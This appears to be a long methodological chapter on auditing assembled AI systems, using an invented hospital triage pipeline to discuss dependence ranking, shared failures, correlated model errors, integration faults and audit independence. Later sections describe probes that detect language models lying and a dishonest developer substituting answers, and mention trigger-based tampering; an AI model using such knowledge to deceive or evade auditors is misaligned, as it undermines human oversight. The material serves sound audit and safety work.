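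These methods are not yet routine. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, reports that existing approaches typically leave uncertainty implicit in narrative discussion or scenarios instead of modelling it with explicit probabilities. An auditor who adopts these methods will therefore have few earlier AI estimates for comparison, and should publish a range with the reasons for it, because a single figure such as 0.01099 would suggest more precision than anyone has.

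NASA's history is a warning against waiting for better data. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of taking astronauts to the Moon and back safely. The result discouraged NASA, which relied on qualitative methods instead until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The estimate may well have been poor, but NASA could have used it to look for the parts of the mission that lowered the probability most.

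For the invented hospital, criticality changes the plan. The auditor had decided not to test the connecting software separately because 300 emergency cases would pass through it anyway. But if the software loses one message in 1,000, those cases have only a 26% chance of revealing it. The auditor would need about 3,000 messages without a loss to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Sending that many is practical because the messages needn't describe realistic patients. The test should include long names, accented letters, two emergencies in the same second and a restart halfway through, since any of these could make the software fail.

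## Dependence: feeder components, shared causes and faulty connections

The invented hospital's fault tree left out the language model, although the risk model and the emergency rule both use its summaries as input. The calculations also assumed that those two components fail independently. Both simplifications make the language model look less dangerous than it is. To correct them, an auditor has to examine what each component supplies to the others, what causes of failure they share, and whether their inputs and outputs fit together.

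### How banks rank models that supply other models

A feeder component is one whose outputs are inputs to other components. Suppose a bank uses one model to forecast house prices and another to estimate its mortgage losses from those forecasts. The house-price model approves no loans, so a bank that judged each model in isolation might give it low priority for testing. But if its forecasts are 10% too high, the bank will underestimate its losses on every mortgage.

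From 2011, US banks used guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance applies the term "materiality", which financial auditors use for errors, to models. It bases a model's materiality on exposure (how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions) and purpose (what the bank uses the model for). Highly material models need rigorous oversight. The bank may simply list an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material.

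The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority takes a similar approach in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. Banks sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity, and the tier determines how thoroughly and how often they validate each model. Whoever validates a model should also reassess its tier independently, so that a tiering error doesn't limit scrutiny of the model indefinitely.

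The Prudential Regulation Authority expects each bank to keep an inventory that shows direct and indirect dependencies between models. The Federal Reserve describes it as sound practice to assess model risk in aggregate, including the risk from shared data, assumptions and methods. But neither regulator explains how the models that depend on a feeder should affect its rank. The invented bank could record that its house-price model supplies the loss model and still leave the house-price model in the lowest tier.

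The US guidance would also fit the hospital poorly. It excludes simple deterministic rules, and it excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. It would therefore cover the hospital's risk model but not its language model or emergency rule. The Prudential Regulation Authority says the UK principles apply to models regardless of technology. Under these principles, banks should also consider similar controls for complex deterministic rules that affect important decisions.

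### The inheritance rule

An auditor can rank a feeder at least as high as the most critical component that depends on it, unless an independent check stands between them. A component that cannot recognise a bad input will usually pass the error on, and the feeder's failure then does as much harm as a failure of the component it supplies.

The words "at least" matter because a feeder component can rank higher than the components it feeds. In the hospital, the language model can cause the accident by itself, since a summary that omits the chest pain can make both the risk model and the emergency rule fail at once. It therefore belongs in first place with the connecting software. Inheritance alone would put it in second place, tied with the risk model and the emergency rule.

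The rule would not help an auditor save money if it made every component critical. To check whether it does, suppose the auditor ranks the hospital's components from 1 to 3. A rank 1 component can leave an emergency patient waiting by failing alone, a rank 2 component can do so only if something else also fails, and a rank 3 component cannot contribute. The table includes the statistics program and the swear-word filter, which is assumed to edit the notes before the language model reads them.

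| Component | Rank in isolation | Components that depend on it | Rank after inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting software | 1 | Screen | 1 |
| Risk model | 2 | Screen | 2 |
| Emergency rule | 2 | None | 2 |
| Nurse's screen | 2 | None | 2 |
| Test set and test tools | 2 | None | 2 |
| Language model | 3 | Risk model, emergency rule | 1 |
| Swear-word filter | 3 | Language model | 1 |
| Past patient records | 3 | Risk model | 2 |
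| Statistics program | 3 | None | 3 |

The swear-word filter moves up the most from its earlier classification. It seemed harmless when the auditor considered only its purpose, but it might remove "bloody" from "vomiting bloody fluid". The language model would then summarize the altered notes accurately, and the summary would not mention the blood.

The objection is partly right, since only the statistics program remains in rank 3 after inheritance. The rule would extend to more components if the auditor traced the language model's own suppliers. A component depends on a feeder only if a bad input stops it from doing its own job. The connecting software receives the risk model's scores but doesn't depend on the risk model, because it can deliver a wrong score as reliably as a right one. If receiving data counted as dependence, the risk model would inherit rank 1 from the software, and the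 objection would be much stronger.

An independent check can also lower a feeder's rank. Suppose the hospital adds a short program that compares the clerk's original notes with the finished summary and alerts a nurse if any of 60 danger words has disappeared. A bad summary now leaves the patient waiting only if this program also fails, so the language model and the filter drop to rank 2. The program is also rank 2, but it is much easier to test than a language model because the auditor can try all 60 words, including common misspellings, in an afternoon.

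The language model's lower rank applies only to failures the program can catch. If "can't feel my left arm" is not on the program's list, the model is still rank 1 for that patient. The check also has to use information that did not come from the feeder. A nurse who reads only the summary, for example, cannot notice what is missing from it. And someone has to act on the check's warnings in time.

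An auditor needs strong evidence about a component with a high inherited rank, but doesn't always need to test it separately. For example, the past records inherit rank 2 from the risk model, but the trained model already reflects most of their faults. Testing the model on a wide range of emergencies therefore provides evidence about both, although it could miss deliberate tampering that takes effect only when a trigger is present.

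The inheritance rule is a shortcut for an auditor who has a list of components and connections but no time to draw a complete fault tree. An auditor who draws the tree doesn't need the rule, because the tree already includes the language model and shows that it can cause the accident alone.

### When two safeguards fail together

The estimate that only 1% of emergencies are missed by both the risk model and the emergency rule assumes that the two fail independently. But one bad summary can make both fail. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for a shared reason.

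Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables both components, and that the rest are independent. If each component fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is approximately:

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the shared cause contributes 0.02 and the independent failures contribute 0.08², or 0.0064. The total is 0.0264, more than two and a half times the original estimate. The next table adds the connecting software's failure probability of 0.001 and applies the results to the hospital's 500 emergencies a year.

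| Shared fraction β | Chance that both safeguards fail | Missed emergencies a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.014 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.026 | 13.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 26.7 |

At β = 0.2, about ten of the 13.7 missed emergencies come from the shared cause, so improving the safeguards in other ways would achieve little. Suppose the hospital added a third safeguard that also read the summary and missed 10% of emergencies. If the three were independent, they would all miss 0.1% of emergencies. With the shared cause, they would all miss about 2.05% (0.02 + 0.08³), only slightly better than with two safeguards.

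Ignoring shared causes is an even bigger mistake when the components are reliable. If each safeguard missed only 1% of emergencies, assuming independence would give an estimate of one joint failure in 10,000 emergencies. With β = 0.2, the estimate would be about one in 480, roughly 20 times as high.

The hospital could reduce the shared fraction by letting the emergency rule read the clerk's original notes. A bad summary would then mislead only the risk model. Both safeguards would still depend on the clerk, so if the clerk forgot to record the chest pain, both might miss it.

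The β of 0.2 is invented, but an auditor can estimate the real figure by testing both safeguards on the same emergencies. In 300 cases, each safeguard would fail about 30 times. Both would fail together in about three cases if they are independent and about eight if β is 0.2. Chance could easily obscure a difference that small, so an auditor can use 300 cases to look for signs of dependence but not to estimate β precisely.

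Both safeguards can also fail when the summary is perfect. For example, an older patient's heart attack may cause only tiredness, which both might miss. To find out whether the summaries caused the joint failures, the auditor can ask a doctor to write new ones for those cases and run both safeguards on them. If both now work, the language model was probably at fault. If both still fail, the hospital needs a safeguard that uses different evidence, such as a heart tracing.

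Before testing, the auditor can look for shared causes by listing each component's inputs, supplier, base model, training data, test set and the people who can change its settings. Anything listed under more than one component is a possible shared cause. Doing the same across companies would have revealed the testing contractor that four AI developers shared.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

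The hospital might instead buy a second language model, from a different supplier, to check the first one's summaries. This would be an independent check only if the two models tended to make different mistakes. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, and the overlap is discouragingly high.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. One dataset contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices.

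Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the team allowed for company and design. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the team knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A hospital that chose two suppliers because their names differed could therefore still get models that make nearly the same errors.

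One limitation of these figures is that some wrong answers are so tempting that even unrelated models would choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to correct for this. They tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten sets of benchmark questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and counted only the agreement beyond what this estimate predicted. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible agreement.

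They also measured how differently the models wrote, using a compression program to find patterns shared by their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. The pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167 on the shared-error scale, and the pairs that wrote most differently averaged 0.086. Choosing models that write differently might halve the excess but would not remove it. The result is a correlation, and Tieman and Markou leave open whether picking models this way would make a combined system more reliable. Differences in the meaning of the answers were barely related to shared errors, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes.

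Other researchers have examined panels of models that judge answers by vote. They measure error correlation, which is 0 if one model's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 if both err on exactly the same items. From this they calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards the other. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

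The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli checked whether the shortfall arose because the models failed on the same hard items. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of it, or 13.5% with a finer measure. But the sample was chosen to include many items on which people disagreed, so some "errors" may be defensible readings.

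Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses, a task that leaves less room for interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A panel of ten weaker judges, built from five openly available models with two prompt styles each, had a lower correlation of 0.21.

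*SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families.

| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges from 5 open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from 3 companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
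| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A panel can still be more accurate than any of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* was. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a shared wrong answer often won the vote.

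Models' confidence may not reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. This check was exploratory and used only 46 questions, some of which may be faulty, and not all of its results were statistically significant.

For the hospital's checking model, the important number is how often both models miss the same danger sign. Suppose each misses 10% of danger signs. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 1%. With a correlation of 0.39, this would rise to about 4.5%, and with 0.56 to about 6%. Nobody measured these correlations on medical notes, so they are only a reason to doubt the 1% figure.

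A weaker model could be a better check if it differs more from the model it checks. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of open ones. A rough calculation using their accuracy figures suggests that two leading models that are each wrong in 8% of cases, with an error correlation of 0.56, would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases. If one of them were replaced with an open model that is wrong in 34% of cases, both would be wrong in about 3.6%.

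But this improvement would take up more of nurses' time, because a nurse would have to resolve every disagreement. The two leading models would disagree in about 6% of cases and the mixed pair in about 35%. The program that looks for 60 missing danger words might achieve more with fewer interruptions, because it works so differently from a language model.

### Faults in the connections

Suppose a patient tells the clerk that crushing chest pain began 20 minutes ago. The language model shortens this to "crushing chest pain", omitting the onset time. Most past records without an onset time came from patients with long-standing complaints, so the risk model learned to treat a missing time as a sign that the problem is old. It therefore gives the patient a low risk score.

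Both components could have passed their own tests. The supplier might have asked doctors whether the summaries contained anything false, and this summary contains nothing false. The hospital's developers might have tested the risk model on past records that included the time of onset, and it might have scored those patients accurately. The fault lies in the connection, because the risk model needs information that the language model's supplier never promised to keep.

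Safety is non-compositional, meaning that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. To conclude that a system works, an auditor needs evidence that each component works when its inputs meet certain conditions, and that the outputs of the components feeding it always meet those conditions. Component tests usually provide only the first kind of evidence, because the testers choose the inputs.

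Omitted information is only one way for a connection to fail. Davis and colleagues list four kinds of integration fault from a study of aerospace systems, and each could easily occur in the hospital:

- **Poor sequencing:** the emergency rule reads the summary before the clerk has finished typing.
- **Inadequate safety margins:** three components may each take up to five minutes, which is acceptable separately but adds up to a 15-minute delay.
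- **Missing warnings:** the connecting software stops, and the screen continues to display old scores as if they were current.
- **Unexpected outputs from unfamiliar inputs:** the clerk types notes in Portuguese, the language model summarises them in Portuguese, and the emergency rule searches only for English words.

Little published work on AI audits would help an auditor find such faults. Most of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed only propose or outline a method.

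The review describes three kinds of integration audit. Inter-component audits cover connections within one AI system, such as between its data and its model. System-environment audits cover how a system fits the people and organisation around it, such as whether doctors use its recommendations properly. Multi-system audits cover connections between AI systems. The review's example of these, a commercial language model whose patient summaries feed a clinical risk model, is nearly identical to the hospital's arrangement.

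Audits of that last site are the least developed. Only 29.3% of the 58 documents covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. Those that did usually examined the supplier's model and the buyer's system separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace the whole chain. Completeness, which includes whether a component receives everything it needs, appeared in 8.6% of the documents and in none of the multi-system audits. An auditor who copied the published methods could therefore miss the dropped time of onset.

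The review relied mainly on academic databases, which it searched in 2024, so it would have missed later work and much of what companies do privately. Its percentages describe what people have written about audits, so they are not evidence of how often assembled AI systems fail.

### When to list a connection as a component

An auditor can't afford to test every possible connection, but most pairs of components exchange no data directly. For instance, the past records never reach the nurse's screen. The auditor can start with the connections that carry data and list a connection as a separate component if it meets two conditions.

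The first condition is that a fault in the connection could make a critical component fail. The second is that there is a specific reason to doubt that the two sides work together correctly, for example because the sender shortens, translates or converts information, or because different companies build the two sides and change them separately. The connection from the language model to the risk model meets both conditions. A connection that sends daily totals to the statistics program would not meet the first, since nothing critical depends on it.

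An auditor can test the connection simply, by asking the risk model's developers what information the model needs and checking whether the language model's summaries preserve it. If 200 sets of notes include a time of onset that the risk model needs, and 30 of the summaries omit it, the connection has a serious fault. The auditor can establish this without the true diagnoses or the risk model's scores.

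Some faults involve several connections, or people as well as software. Several connections together cause the 15-minute delay, and the harm from old scores on the screen depends on whether the nurse notices they are old. The assembled system therefore needs its own entry if timing or human reactions could cause a material failure, or if the audit's conclusion will be about the whole system. The hospital's system meets both conditions. An auditor who tested only the parts but reported on the whole system would risk the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

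### Why end-to-end tests are not enough

An end-to-end test sends a case through the whole system and checks the final result. These tests include every component and connection, but they are an inefficient way to find rare failures, so they are a poor substitute for component tests.

Suppose the emergency rule always misses a kind of heart attack that affects one patient in 5,000. An auditor would need about 15,000 randomly chosen patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. An auditor who tests the rule directly can instead write summaries of the twenty most common kinds of heart attack and find the fault the same day.

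An auditor can avoid some of this work by sending only emergencies through the system. But when the rule misses an emergency, the risk model may still give the patient a high score, so the rule's failure doesn't show in the system's output. Suppose an update doubles the rule's miss rate from 10% to 20%, while the risk model still misses 10% independently and the connecting software still fails once in 1,000. The system's miss rate rises from about 1.1% to 2.1%. The auditor would need about 70 emergencies to test the rule directly, and about 860 to test the system end to end, for an 80% chance of noticing the change with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

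A hidden failure still matters, because the hospital has lost part of its protection. If a later update makes the risk model worse too, many more patients will wait, and the auditor's earlier end-to-end results will have given little warning. End-to-end results also show only that a patient waited, so the auditor has to look inside the system to find out whether the summary, the rule or a lost message was responsible.

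The auditor can learn more from an end-to-end test by saving each component's output. The hospital's auditor already planned to send 300 emergency patients' notes through the emergency route. If the notes also go through the risk model, and the auditor saves every summary, score and decision, the same 300 cases will show how often each safeguard fails, how often both fail together and how often the summary omits the time of onset. The auditor would still need separate tests for rare kinds of heart attack and for lost messages, which occur only once in 1,000.

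## Dividing a limited budget and relying on others' tests

The invented hospital's auditor now wants to run 300 emergency cases, write summaries of rare heart attacks and send 3,000 messages through the connecting software. The developers may already have done some of this, and the language model's supplier may have tested its summaries. The first step in dividing the budget is to decide which of that work the auditor can safely accept, because accepting it frees time for other tests.

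### When to accept the developer's tests

Many large companies employ internal auditors to check their own controls. IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) explains when an external auditor can use their work. The external auditor first judges whether the internal auditors are objective, competent and systematic. If they fall short on any of these, the external auditor cannot use any of their work, however strong they are on the others.

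If the internal auditors pass, the external auditor relies on them less as the risk of a material error rises and as the work requires more judgement. Internal auditors can often watch a stock count, which requires little judgement, but the external auditor has to decide whether the company is likely to stay in business. Unless the risk is low, the internal auditors' work will rarely be enough, so the external auditor has to do some tests directly. The external auditor must also repeat some of the internal auditors' work and remains solely responsible for the opinion.

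The same rules would exclude much of what AI developers call evaluation. The IAASB does not count people with operational duties as internal auditors. It treats their checks as part of the company's controls, which the external auditor may then need to test. By analogy, if the engineers who built the invented hospital's risk model also tested it, their results show that the developers have a testing process, but the auditor shouldn't count those results as audit work.

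Suppose instead that the invented hospital's developers have a separate test team that reports to the board. The team sent 3,000 messages through the connecting software and counted how many arrived. Counting took almost no judgement, so the auditor could repeat a few hundred of these tests and accept the rest, but should also send some difficult messages of their own because the software is so critical. The team also read 1,000 summaries and passed 990 as clinically adequate. Grading the summaries took a lot of judgement and the risk is serious, so the auditor should ask a doctor to regrade a random sample of those that passed. A sample of 100 would almost certainly include an inadequate summary if 5% of those passed were inadequate, and would have about a 63% chance of including one if 1% were.

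Repeating a test shows whether the team did it properly, but not whether it was the right test. If the 1,000 summaries included no heart attacks, the regraded sample won't include any either.

An external auditor can also direct internal auditors to carry out tests, which the IAASB calls direct assistance. The internal auditors may not make significant judgements or report on work they have already done for the company. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 610 (Revised June 2013)* (2013) prohibits direct assistance, including by internal auditors of overseas companies in a group when the group auditor relies on the result.

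A ban would be harder to apply to AI, because an unreleased model may run only on the developer's computers, operated by the developer's engineers. The auditor could let the engineers run the tests, but should choose the inputs, keep them secret until just before the tests, and collect the raw outputs.

### Reports that leave out a supplier

Some evidence comes from another company's auditor. A payroll firm that serves 400 employers can hire one auditor to write a report that all the employers' auditors use, which avoids 400 wasteful separate inspections. A type 1 report covers the firm's description of its controls and how well it designed them. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the tests and their results.

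The payroll firm may itself depend on a supplier, such as a data centre. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), its edition of an international standard, defines two ways to treat the supplier's controls. In the inclusive method, the payroll firm's description and the auditor's work both cover the relevant controls at the data centre. In the carve-out method, the description mentions what the data centre does, but neither the description nor the auditor's work covers its controls. The auditor still examines how the payroll firm monitors the data centre, but that monitoring may consist only of someone at the payroll firm reading a report by the data centre's own auditor.

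According to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, the description must also state the types of control the firm expects the data centre to have. A reader could easily mistake these expectations for findings.

Guidance from the US accountants' body AICPA lets managers of the company under examination choose between the two methods for a SOC 2 report, a common report on a service company's controls. Managers don't get this choice in the AICPA's separate examination of a company's cybersecurity programme, because they remain responsible for every control in the programme, including those that a third party operates.

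An auditor who receives a report with a carve-out has to fill the gap. Under the Financial Reporting Council's *Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organization* (2018), an employer's auditor must examine the data centre's services separately if they are relevant to the employer's accounts. If the auditor can't get enough evidence about the payroll service, the auditor must modify the opinion. The auditor also has to check:

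- whether the report's author is competent and independent of the payroll firm;
- whether the report covers a suitable period, and how long ago the tests took place;
- whether the tests are relevant to this employer's accounts;
- whether the employer operates the controls that the payroll firm assumes its customers have.

These checks work well for a system card, the document in which a provider describes a model and its test results. Because a card is usually the provider's account of its own work, it is weaker evidence than even a type 1 report unless an independent auditor has given an opinion on it.

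Suppose the card for the invented hospital's language model lists a 2% rate of serious omissions in medical summaries. The supplier measured this rate in March on discharge letters, but since June the hospital has used a newer version to summarise a clerk's hurried notes. The supplier also advises customers in the card to have a clinician compare each summary with the original, but the hospital's nurse sees only a score. The card would fail the checks on timing, relevance and customers' own controls, so the 2% figure should barely reduce the auditor's testing.

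The card may also contain an unstated carve-out, meaning that it relies on an organisation whose work nobody examined. If a contractor ran the supplier's safety tests and nobody examined the contractor's test environment, readers have no independent evidence that the environment worked. This gap can matter a great deal, as it did when four AI developers used a faulty environment from Irregular. An auditor can ask the supplier which organisations contributed data, tests or safeguards, and mark each one as examined or carved out. If a carved-out organisation's failure would be serious, the auditor needs another report, a direct test or a narrower conclusion.

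### Grading an audit's independence

ISA 610 treats objectivity as a matter of degree but offers no scale for it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes one for audits of AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision. Its protocol gives an audit three scores, each from 0 to 3, and covers audits in which the auditor also uses AI.

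| Score | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model version, safeguards, tools and hosting | The audited system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The company that keeps the logs |
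| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that fabricates records before signing them |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component or data path | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The audit's grade is the lowest of its three scores. For example, if a regulator appoints an auditor (3) who uses the developer's own model (0) to read the system's account of itself (0), the grade is 0. If a developer refuses to disclose which models and tools its system uses, the second score cannot exceed 1. A human who repeats a check without AI scores 3 for that check.

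Suppose the invented hospital pays an outside firm (2), which screens the summaries with another supplier's language model and tools (2) but relies on logs that the developers can edit (1). The audit's grade is 1. Having a regulator appoint the firm wouldn't raise that grade, but having an outside witness hold signed copies of the logs would raise it to 2.

The argument for taking the minimum is that a single weakness is enough for someone to get an undeserved good report. A captured auditor can approve anything, an auditor with the same blind spots will miss the fault, and false records can mislead an honest and capable auditor. The IAASB uses similar reasoning when it refuses to let competence compensate for a lack of objectivity.

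But grading an audit by its lowest score treats a 2 on one scale as about as good as a 2 on another, and Ghanem and Al-Bander show that it may not be. They calculated how often different audits would catch and report faults that the audited system had missed. An internal team with scores of 1, 3 and 3 would report at least 51.6% of each type of fault, while an outside firm with scores of 2, 2 and 2 would report as few as 45.8% of some types. The internal team therefore does better in the worst case, even though its lowest score gives it the lower grade.

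They also compared the minimum with other rules across all 64 combinations of scores, after converting scores and worst-case detection rates to a common scale. The minimum overstated the detection rate in 27% of combinations and understated it in 23%. The average of the three scores overstated it in 92%. The product of the scores overstated it in 16% but understated it in 34%, and ranked the combinations slightly better than the minimum did.

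All these detection rates come from inputs that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose. For instance, they assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. When they varied two of these inputs, the detection rate for faults that an internal team using the developer's own model family could see at all ranged from 2% to 16%. Nobody has compared the grades with results from real audits.

The minimum of the three scores is therefore justified as a warning, because one low score can undo the other two and auditors should not average it away. It is a poor way to choose between two audits with different weaknesses, so readers need all three scores. A high grade also doesn't show what the audit covered. A company that applied the protocol to its own web-page records found 74 readings that had stopped at exactly the software's size limit, and the signature on such a record can be genuine even if half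 the page is missing.

### Dividing the remaining days

Suppose the invented hospital's auditor has arranged to cover the language model, the emergency rule and the test tools. Twenty days remain for the connecting software, the risk model and the nurse's screen. The value of testing each one is:

value = chance of a serious fault × harm if it remains × chance that testing finds it

This assumes that the developers repair whatever the auditor finds. The first two factors together give the expected harm before testing, measured here by the number of emergency patients left waiting. All the figures are invented.

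| Component | Chance of a serious fault | Patients harmed if it remains | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting software | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Risk model | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| Nurse's screen | 30% | 10 | 3 |

For the third factor, suppose that t days of testing find a fault with probability 1 − e^(−t/5). Five days would find it 63% of the time, ten days 86% and fifteen days 95%. Each extra day raises the probability by less than the one before because the easy faults turn up early.

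The auditor should spend each hour where it averts the most harm. The software comes first because testing it initially averts harm to 20 ÷ 5, or 4, patients a day, compared with 2 for the risk model and 0.6 for the screen. After about three and a half days, the software's rate has fallen to 2, and the auditor should start dividing time between the software and the risk model. The auditor should start testing the screen only when both rates have fallen to 0.6, after about 15.5 days in total, and should skip it if less time than that is available.

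For a component with expected harm h, testing reduces expected harm at a rate of (h/5)·e^(−t/5) per day after t days. In the best plan, this rate is the same for every component the auditor tests. The remaining expected harm, h·e^(−t/5), must therefore equal the same value k for each, which gives t = 5 ln(h/k). The three times add up to 20 days when k is about 2.22, with 11.0 days for the software, 7.5 for the risk model and 1.5 for the screen. The expected harm remaining across the three components is about 6.7, so testing averts 33 − 6.7, or 26.3.

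The next table compares this plan with others. In the last three rows, the auditor makes a mistake and then divides the days as well as possible given that mistake.

| Plan | Software | Risk model | Screen | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 11.0 days | 7.5 days | 1.5 days | 26.3 |
| Leave out the screen | 11.7 | 8.3 | 0 | 26.2 |
| Equal split | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 24.3 |
| Confuse the software's harm with the risk model's | 7.5 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 25.2 |
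| Put the software's harm at 2 instead of 20 | 3.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 20.6 |
| Leave out the software | 0 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 11.5 |

The equal split averts 2.0 fewer units of harm than the best plan, while leaving out the software averts 14.8 fewer, a shortfall about seven times as large. More time would hardly help an auditor who left out the software, because the other two components have a combined expected harm of only 13. An auditor who underestimates the software's harm tenfold still averts 20.6 units, because three days of testing catch almost half of the software's faults.

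An auditor with a week to plan should therefore spend most of it checking that the list includes every dangerous component, and very little deciding whether to test the software for ten days or twelve. The plan's inputs are guesses, but bad guesses do little harm unless one of them leaves a dangerous component with no testing time.

The best plan also depends on how quickly testing works. If automated tests found software faults two and a half times as fast, with e^(−t/2) instead of e^(−t/5), the software would get only 7.0 days and the risk model 9.5, even though the software would still have twice the risk model's expected harm. Small allocations are often not worth making. If every component needed a day of preparation before testing could find anything, testing all three would avert 24.9, while leaving out the screen would avert 25.3.

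The auditor can account for other people's tests by adjusting the chance of a fault. Suppose the developers ran a test that catches 80% of serious faults in the connecting software, and it found none. The chance of a fault falls from 10% to 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or 2.2%, and the expected harm falls from 20 to 4.3. If the auditor thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developers ran the test properly, the expected harm falls only to 12.5. The auditor might spend half a day repeating part of the test, since the result could free several days for other work.

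### Trading access for data and computing

The allocation model treats time as the only scarce resource, but auditors also negotiate over what they may see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the researchers' report. Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor who is refused one resource can compensate with more of another.

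They simulated three audit tasks in which a small neural network, called a probe, played the auditor. They varied three resources:

- **Access:** the probe saw only the model's output, or also its numerical confidence, or also its hidden layers, the internal signals from which the model computes its answer.
- **Data:** the number of questions and answers available to the probe.
- **Computing:** the size of the probe, from 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers.

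For each task, they trained probes with many combinations of the three, repeating each combination 64 times with different random choices. They then scored the probes on cases with known answers.

In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The team trained 1,650 small models for this task. Using a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and with reasonably large probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so looking inside the model adds little once the probe has seen enough outputs.

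In the second task, each probe received a query and an answer and had to detect whether a dishonest developer had substituted the model's answer to a different query. The team measured success as the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the output scored about 0.5 however much data or computing they had. Adding the confidence figure raised the score by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the one nearest the input by another 0.05. Extra queries helped little beyond about 100 per model.

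For the third task, the probe had to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies came from a public dataset in which instructions told the models to deceive. On the same scale, the average results were:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe without access to a model's hidden layers therefore needed thirty times as much data to come close to a probe with access to one. Each further layer added at most 0.01, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Mistral was the only one of the four models for which enough data could fully replace access to the hidden layers.

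So data can replace access completely in the fairness task, partly in lie detection, and not at all in the second task when the probe uses only outputs. If the invented hospital's supplier refuses to let the auditor look inside its language model, the auditor could accept more test cases instead when comparing groups of patients. But if the auditor suspects that the supplier is tampering with the answers, more test cases would be a poor substitute for access.

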